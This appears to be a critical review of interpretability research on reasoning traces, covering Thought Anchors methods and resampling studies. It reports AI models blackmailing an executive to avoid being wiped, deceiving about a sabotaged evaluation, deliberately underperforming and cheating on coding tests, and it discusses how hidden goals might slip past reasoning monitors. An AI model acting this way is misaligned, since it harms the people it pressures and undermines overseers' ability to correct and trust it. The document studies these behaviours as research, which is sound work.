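Resampling and attention suppression measure different kinds of effect. Suppose a model writes a plan, then a result that follows from the plan, then a conclusion based on the result. Resampling the plan can change both later sentences, so the plan can have a large total effect on the conclusion. Attention suppression leaves the text of the result unchanged. If the conclusion depends only on the result, blocking attention to the plan should barely change the model's predictions, so the plan has little direct effect.

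The word "direct" is slightly imprecise here, because blocking a sentence also stops the tokens in between from relaying its information within the network. The measure includes those relayed effects and excludes only effects that work by changing the words the model writes.

The main objection to suppression is that models are never trained to continue a text with one sentence hidden. A large change in the model's predictions might mean that the later sentence uses the hidden content, or only that the gap has disrupted the model. Resampling avoids this problem because the model always works from a complete text that it wrote itself. Suppression also assumes that probabilities for individual tokens capture what a sentence means, but some of the change could be in wording alone.

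For these reasons, Bogdan and colleagues checked the suppression matrix against the one from resampling. The two correlated positively in 19 of the 20 traces, with an average correlation of .20. For pairs of sentences fewer than five apart, where there is less room for indirect effects, the average rose to .34.

They call these correlations substantial, given that the measures capture partly different things and that resampling is noisy. The point about noise is fair, since each resampled link has sampling error. The agreement gets stronger among sentences that are all close together, whereas it should weaken if the matrices agreed merely because nearby sentences have stronger links in both. The correlations therefore support using attention suppression as a rough guide to which links exist, but they are too low to justify trusting any single link without further evidence.

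### The hexadecimal problem

Bogdan and colleagues applied all their methods to one problem, finding how many binary digits, or bits, the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, so five digits give 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count.

The model starts with the shortcut and reaches 20 bits in sentence 8. Its chance of answering correctly declines from sentence 6 to sentence 12. Sentence 12 expresses doubt about the answer and mentions possibly converting the number or checking for a leading zero. Sentence 13 then proposes calculating the number's decimal value and working out the bits from that. The chance of a correct answer rises sharply at sentence 13, which has the highest counterfactual importance in the trace.

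The appendix lists five sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13. The two that led to a correct answer propose converting the number, either to decimal or step by step. The other three led to wrong answers, even though one of them begins by stating that the first digit is 0110 in binary, which includes the zero that explains the error. The decimal method seems to have helped because it produces 19 without the model having to notice the zero.

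The model then calculates that the number is 419,430 in decimal. Since this is between 2¹⁸ = 262,144 and 2¹⁹ = 524,288, the number has 19 bits. Sentences 42 to 45 note that this conflicts with the model's earlier answer and that there may be a mistake. The model repeats the conversion, gets 419,430 again, and confirms the 19 bits. Sentence 65 is a question about why the answers differ, and sentence 66 gives the possible explanation that leading zeros don't count.

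The table lists the sentences that Bogdan and colleagues identify with each method. An arrow means that blocking the first sentence markedly affected the second.

| Sentence | What it does | Method that singles it out |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Doubts the 20 bits | Suppression (12 → 43, 12 → 66) |
| 13 | Proposes the decimal conversion | Resampling |
| 20 | Starts computing each term | Receiver heads |
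| 32 | Reaches 419,430 | Suppression (32 → 46, 32 → 59) |
| 34 | Recalls the formula for the number of bits | Receiver heads |
| 42 | Recalls the earlier answer of 20 | Receiver heads |
| 43 | States that the answer is now 19 | Suppression (12 → 43, 43 → 65) |
| 46 | Starts rechecking the calculations | Receiver heads and suppression |
| 59 | Accepts the recalculated value | Receiver heads and suppression |
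| 64 | Returns to the 20 bits | Receiver heads |
| 65 | Asks why the answers differ | Suppression (43 → 65) |
| 66 | Suggests leading zeros | Suppression (12 → 66) |

Bogdan and colleagues see two structures in the links between sentences. In one, a doubtful answer leads to a discrepancy and then to an explanation. In the other, the model computes a value, decides to check it and confirms it. They tentatively call these structures "circuits", a term that interpretability researchers normally use for connected components inside a network.

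The story is plausible, and the three methods complement each other well. Resampling finds the turning point, receiver heads mark where the stages of the work begin or end, and suppression connects distant sentences. But the methods mostly single out different sentences, so they converge less than the paper's conclusion suggests. Only sentences 46 and 59 appear under two methods, although 42 and 64 are next to sentences that suppression picks out. The most important sentence according to resampling isn't among the receiver-head examples.

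Sentence 66 introduces the explanation but doesn't settle the answer. It is followed by a confused account of leading digits, a return to 20 bits in sentence 68, and a question in sentence 71 about which answer is correct. Sentence 72 gives the clearest explanation, which is that the 20 bits include leading zeros that don't count. The rollouts don't all reach the right answer until after sentence 73.

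The link from sentence 12 to sentence 66 may also have a simple explanation, since both sentences mention leading zeros. Blocking the first mention could make the second less likely because the model can't return to an earlier idea, or because it can't copy the phrase. Resampling sentence 12 with replacements that express doubt but don't mention zeros would help show whether the doubt or the mention matters. The researchers based their account on five prominent links, while the first 74 sentences of the trace alone form about 2,700 pairs, so a test like this would add a good deal to their evidence.

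### Graphs of whole traces

Readers can explore this trace and others on thought-anchors.com, the researchers' open-source site. It displays each trace as a directed acyclic graph, a network of one-way links that never loops back, because a sentence can only influence later ones. Each node is a sentence, and more important sentences have larger nodes. Dashed grey lines show causal effects between sentences. Hovering over a node shows its properties and lets the reader compare alternative rollouts. In the June 2025 version of the paper, the graph uses the resampling measures, so its lines represent total effects and may not match the direct links in the hexadecimal case study.

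The researchers also collected a different set of dependencies by asking GPT-4o which earlier sentences each sentence used. They instructed it to be conservative but as comprehensive as possible, and to make sure a path led to the final answer. A graph built from these labels would show how a reader might reconstruct the argument, and some of its connections could exist only because the prompt required them.

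The code and the rollouts are public, so other researchers can try new similarity filters or importance measures without repeating the experiment.

The October 2025 revision of *Thought Anchors* uses links between sentences to study whole problems. Bogdan and colleagues report that the links can help predict how difficult a problem is and can show how far questions in different subjects involve sequential reasoning, in which steps build on one another in order, or more diffuse reasoning. These applications are useful because they don't depend on any single link being right. A pattern across hundreds of noisy links can still be informative. Models tend to write more about harder problems, so length is the obvious rival predictor of difficulty. The links are worth measuring for this purpose only if they predict difficulty better than a sentence count does.

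The later paper *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, introduces AttriCoT, a method that estimates how much each unit of a trace affects the probability of the units after it. Like attention suppression, it needs a number of passes proportional to the number of units, but it doesn't require access to the model's attention. In tests on five datasets and four reasoning models, its estimates matched the models' behaviour better than those of alternative methods. The structure of the reasoning again differed notably between subjects, and it also differed notably between models.

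## Stated motives and unmentioned hints: what resampling shows

A model may write that it must survive and then threaten someone. A single trace can't show whether the model would have made the same threat without writing that first, so Macar and colleagues use resampling to study how traces can mislead readers, either by including reasons that made no difference or by omitting influences that did.

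### Ideas that come back

Counterfactual importance underrates an idea that the model would return to anyway, such as the observation that an executive's affair gives the model leverage over him. Resilience measures how persistently such an idea returns. The researchers resample from the sentence and use an embedding model to find the closest match in the new continuation. If the similarity is above a threshold, set at the median, the idea has survived that round, and they resample from the matching sentence. They repeat this until nothing in the continuation is similar enough. The resilience score is the number of rounds the idea survives.

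Counterfactual++ importance uses only the rollouts in which the idea never returns:

importance++(Sᵢ) = D_KL[p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A)].

The formula is the same as for ordinary counterfactual importance, except that every new sentence Tⱼ, not only the first, must differ in meaning from Sᵢ.

The stricter condition also creates a problem, because the model's later choices determine which rollouts qualify. A rollout that never mentions leverage may differ in other ways too, for example because the model treated the task as routine email sorting from the start. The measure can then attribute the effects of a different line of reasoning to one sentence. This matters most for plans, because a model that never again proposes to threaten the executive will rarely threaten him. Planning sentences should therefore score fairly high almost by construction.

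### The blackmail study

In a scenario adapted from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a model plays an AI assistant named Alex. Alex learns from company emails that its employer will wipe it at 5 p.m. and install a successor, and that Kyle Johnson, the executive in charge of the wipe, is having an affair.

Macar and colleagues tested two Qwen models, Llama Nemotron Ultra and DeepSeek R1. They resampled 20 traces from each model, all of which ended in blackmail. GPT-4.1-mini labelled the sentences by function and sorted the models' responses into six types, ranging from acceptance of the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

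Self-preservation sentences, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds of resampling. Their counterfactual++ importance was very low, at about 0.001 to 0.003, while planning sentences scored higher. Ordinary counterfactual importance had differed little between the categories. Inserting self-preservation sentences into traces barely changed the blackmail rate.

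If about half the rollouts end in blackmail, a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003 corresponds to a change of only two to four percentage points. With 100 rollouts on each side, chance alone would produce an average divergence of about 0.01. The much lower averages suggest that the outcome hardly varied in many of the comparisons, or that the calculation smoothed or pooled the results. If the outcome hardly varied, that would weaken the finding, since no sentence can have much effect once the model is almost certain to blackmail. Blackmail rates before and after each self-preservation sentence would show whether this happened.

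### From the sentence to the motive

The researchers conclude that self-preservation statements are more like after-the-fact rationalisations than causes, and that this challenges the idea that self-preservation drives the blackmail. The second conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. Removing a sentence about survival leaves the threat to the model in the prompt, where several emails mention the wipe. The model can draw on those emails at every step without writing that it wants to survive.

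The sentence categories also don't separate the motive from the plan. In one of the researchers' examples of planning, the model proposes to expose Kyle's affair "unless he cancels the wipe". That sentence includes the motive for the blackmail, so some of the effect of wanting to avoid the wipe may count as an effect of planning.

Macar and colleagues are more careful in their discussion, where they call the result a null finding. They say it isn't definitive evidence about self-preservation in current models, because their measures only use text and may miss what happens inside the network. They also acknowledge that their experiments focus on specific prompts. They still consider the result suggestive, since models often have to write down their goals when they reason about complex situations.

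Anthropic tested the motive more directly by changing the prompt. When the emails contained neither a threat to the model nor a conflict over goals, none of the 16 models blackmailed anyone. When the company planned to replace the model with a successor that had the same goals, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 86% of samples and DeepSeek R1 in 66%, but Qwen3-235B never did. So the threat of replacement is enough to cause blackmail in some models, including a version of one that Macar and Bogdan tested.

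This doesn't prove that those models want to survive. Some of them reasoned that their shutdown would harm the company, and others doubted the description of their successor. Anthropic suspected a mixture of self-preservation, faulty reasoning and distrust of the setup. Motives are even harder to separate in the resampling study's version of the scenario, because its emails combine the planned wipe with a vague disagreement about strategy.

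A later case suggests that removing sentences can miss much of a motive's effect. In *Why did my model do that*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues (2026) concluded that DeepSeek R1 deceived people about a sabotaged evaluation because it wanted to be consistent with what it took to be its own earlier behaviour. According to a commenter's summary, R1 deceived 46.9% of the time when a previous instance of the model had done the tampering. Removing the sentences about its identity reduced this to 33%, while changing the culprit in the prompt to a whistleblowing developer reduced it to 7.4%. Resampling did detect the motive here, so it can detect some motives. But the prompt change had almost three times the effect, although it may have changed more than R1's sense of identity.

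Prompt changes can mislead too. The same post originally concluded that confusion about the user's wishes fully explained why OpenAI's o3 deliberately underperformed on a test. A researcher who had worked on earlier tests of o3 objected that some combination of prompt changes can almost always make a bad behaviour disappear, and cited results that confusion didn't explain. The authors agreed that they had worded their conclusion too strongly.

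Another reason for caution is that an internal state can push a model towards bad behaviour without appearing in any sentence that resampling could remove. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a pattern of activations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represents desperation. An early version of the model blackmailed in 22% of trials across scenarios like this one. Artificially strengthening the desperation pattern raised that rate, and strengthening a pattern for calm lowered it. In a separate test on impossible coding tasks, strengthening the desperation pattern led to more cheating, sometimes with reasoning that still read as composed.

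Desperation is different from self-preservation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) offers another, less personal explanation, tracing the blackmail by Claude 4 models largely to safety training that consisted mostly of ordinary chat. When these models acted as agents, they seem to have fallen back on what they had learned from their original training text about AI characters in dramatic stories. In one related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on a large set of documents about Claude's principles, with an emphasis on stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

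This explanation fits the resampling result quite well. If a model is continuing a familiar kind of story, a line about survival may be something a character in that story would say, and the plot can go on without it. But the evidence for it comes from Claude models, and nobody has shown that the four models in the resampling study blackmail for the same reason. The safest conclusion is that the four models' explicit statements about survival had little measurable effect on the outcome. The threat to their survival may still have mattered, and Anthropic's experiments suggest that it did for at least some models.

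### Editing a model's reasoning

Earlier researchers often inserted handwritten sentences into a model's reasoning. Macar and colleagues call such edits off-policy, meaning the model wouldn't plausibly have written the sentence at that point. They also call an edit off-policy if the sentence comes from another model, or from the same model in a different context. To make an on-policy edit, they let the model write many possible next sentences and keep one with the meaning they want.

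The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage the model from blackmail or from revealing the affair to others, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. The off-policy edits had almost no effect, while some on-policy edits eliminated the behaviour. The researchers argue that a model often ignores or corrects text that doesn't fit its reasoning.

The immediate effects differ much less. On-policy sentences led to a shift in the blackmail plan 67.4% of the time, compared with 62.0% to 64.7% for the three kinds of off-policy sentence. On-policy sentences had no visible effect in 11.4% of cases, compared with roughly a quarter for the others. Most of that difference comes from cases where the model acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan.

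One reason may be that a "plan shift" can go in any direction. For example, after the researchers inserted the handwritten question "But wait, is this really the right approach?", the model stopped considering Kyle's passcode and began considering how to exploit his affair. This counts as a plan shift but does not discourage misconduct.

The on-policy sentences may also have worked better because they were more specific. "However, that's speculative" refers to the idea just before it, while "But I'm not sure" could refer to almost anything. Comparing equally specific sentences would separate the effect of relevance from that of plausibility. The immediate pattern partly reversed in mathematics, where handwritten edits shifted the plan 64.7% of the time and on-policy edits 55.1%, so the advantage of on-policy edits seems to depend on the task.

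### Following a hint without mentioning it

Reasoning is unfaithful when it omits something that influenced the answer. To study how this happens, Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with and without a hint. The hint was a remark that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer.

The model answered each question 100 times in both conditions. The researchers selected 40 questions where the hint raised the frequency of the wrong answer by at least ten percentage points. For each, they chose a trace in which the model gave the professor's answer without mentioning the professor.

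They then took the first sentence of the trace, placed it in a prompt with the same question but no hint, and let the model continue 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. Since the new prompt has no hint, any extra tendency to give the hinted answer must come from the transplanted text. The method resembles activation patching, in which researchers copy internal activations from one run of a model into another.

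The probability of the hinted answer usually rose gradually as the researchers transplanted more of the trace, with no single sentence causing most of the increase. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, the LessWrong post in which Bogdan and his colleagues first presented the experiment, gives the example of a 30-sentence trace, where the model might give the hinted answer 10% of the time with none of the trace and 30% of the time after the first eight sentences. Across all the traces, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint, which suggests that it reconsidered less.

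However, the upward trend alone isn't evidence of a hint. The researchers chose traces that ended in the hinted answer, so the last part of each trace was almost bound to favour it. A trace that reached the same wrong answer without a hint might produce a similar curve. The gradual rise is more informative, but it also needs to be compared with traces without a hint, since ordinary reasoning may build up gradually too.

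*Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, a 2026 replication, provides a related control by transferring the same traces to two smaller models. It first removes repeated questions from the released data, whose 47 entries contained only 38 different questions. The table shows how often each model chose the hinted answer with none of the trace and with all of it. The figures cover 28 questions for the original model and 36 for the smaller models.

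| Model | None of the trace | Whole trace |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 30.3% | 99.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.7% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.6% | 77.1% |

The replication also transplanted traces in which the 14B model had seen no hint and answered correctly. These raised the smaller models' rate of correct answers about as much as the hinted traces had raised their rate of wrong answers. Much of the effect therefore comes from models following whatever reasoning is in their own trace. Qwen3-1.7B sometimes resisted, mainly when the transplanted reasoning conflicted with the answer it already favoured. It resisted correct reasoning on six questions and hinted reasoning on seven, so it wasn't detecting bias.

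These results also complicate the account of off-policy edits. A whole trace from a 14B model had a large effect on a model from another family, even though the text was off-policy for that model. A single off-policy sentence may be easier to ignore than a long, coherent argument.

### Nudged reasoning or rationalisation

Bogdan and his colleagues call this kind of unfaithfulness nudged reasoning. A model makes many small choices as it writes, such as which fact to recall or whether to question a conclusion, and a hint slightly raises the chance of choices that favour one answer. In the post's example, a sentence supporting that answer might have a 5% chance of appearing without the hint and a 10% chance with it. The model may leave the hint out because mentioning it wouldn't help solve the problem, without trying to conceal it.

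The main alternative is post-hoc rationalisation, in which the model has already settled on the hinted answer and writes an argument to justify it. Macar and colleagues accept that this partly fits their results, but they consider the reasoning genuine, though biased. They point out that more than 80% of hints fail to change a model's answer. However, the experiment uses the cases where hints did change the answer, and the model could still be rationalising in those.

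The transplants can't distinguish between the two accounts either. Even if a model had chosen its answer at the start, its one-sided arguments could gradually make the same model more likely to give that answer without the hint. A better test would leave the hint in place and resample from each point in the trace. If the hinted answer were almost certain from the first sentence, the model would probably be rationalising. If it became more likely as the trace went on, the reasoning would be helping to produce the answer.

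A commenter raised a different objection to the claim that the reasoning has a function. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Lanham, Chen and colleagues, had found that cutting a trace short often leaves the answer unchanged. Bogdan conceded that the post should have discussed this. He replied that reasoning can act as a check that only occasionally overturns an answer. This is a good defence of reasoning in general, but it doesn't show that the reasoning mattered in any particular trace, and a model that only confirms its initial answer is quite close to one that is rationalising.

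The post reports further evidence for nudging. The sentences that most increased support for the hinted answer tended to be ones the hint had made more likely. The researchers also tested whether the hint worked entirely by suppressing error correction. It did affect error correction, but they found no evidence that this explained the whole effect. The word "nudge" depends on most of the changes in token probabilities being small, such as from 10% to 15%, which the researchers suspected but hadn't systematically tested.

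### Bias in judging job applicants

The same idea applies to hiring, where a model's reasoning almost never mentions an applicant's race or gender. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job, changing only the name on each of eight résumés. They grouped similar sentences from thousands of traces and used resampling to estimate how each kind of sentence affected the decision. Remarks that a candidate was too senior often made an interview less likely, while reminders that the question was only whether to offer an interview made one more likely. Sentences that were more common for Black women than for white men tended to favour an interview (r = .25), which matches the decisions' bias towards Black women. On average, the sentences accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions between the two groups, and the result was statistically significant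 for five of the eight résumés. That percentage comes from an ordinary regression without resampling, so it may partly reflect sentences that only announce a decision the model has already made.

### Monitoring reasoning that leaves things out

In *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, Bogdan and his coauthors say that monitoring a model's reasoning is "poised to be very useful" even though that reasoning can be unfaithful, and that developers shouldn't abandon readable reasoning. But in their informal tests, nudges were hard to spot. Smaller models saw nothing wrong with the hinted traces. Frontier models often agreed with the flawed reasoning too, even though they could easily answer the questions on their own.

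Statistical differences may be easier to detect than logical errors. A classifier that only counted words could tell hinted traces from unhinted ones 65% to 75% of the time, helped by the rarity of words such as "wait" and "maybe". A monitor with that accuracy would raise far too many false alarms if hidden influences were rare.

The post argues that to favour a sentence that secretly serves a bad aim, a model has to recognise the connection within a single forward pass. It can't work out a complicated scheme in its written reasoning without exposing the aim. Monitoring that reasoning would therefore limit how intelligently the model could pursue hidden goals, even if the monitoring missed the individual nudges.

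This argument is convincing for schemes that need long planning, provided the model can't hide the planning in apparently innocent text, which the post acknowledges it might. The argument is weaker for a simple, persistent bias. In the post's example, a model advising a government has a hidden goal of provoking conflicts with other countries and slightly favours the measures most likely to do so. Each piece of advice might look reasonable, so a monitor that reads them one at a time would have little reason to flag any. Comparing the model's advice across many similar cases would give the monitor a better chance of detecting the bias, much as changing the names on otherwise identical résumés exposes a bias that no single trace mentions.
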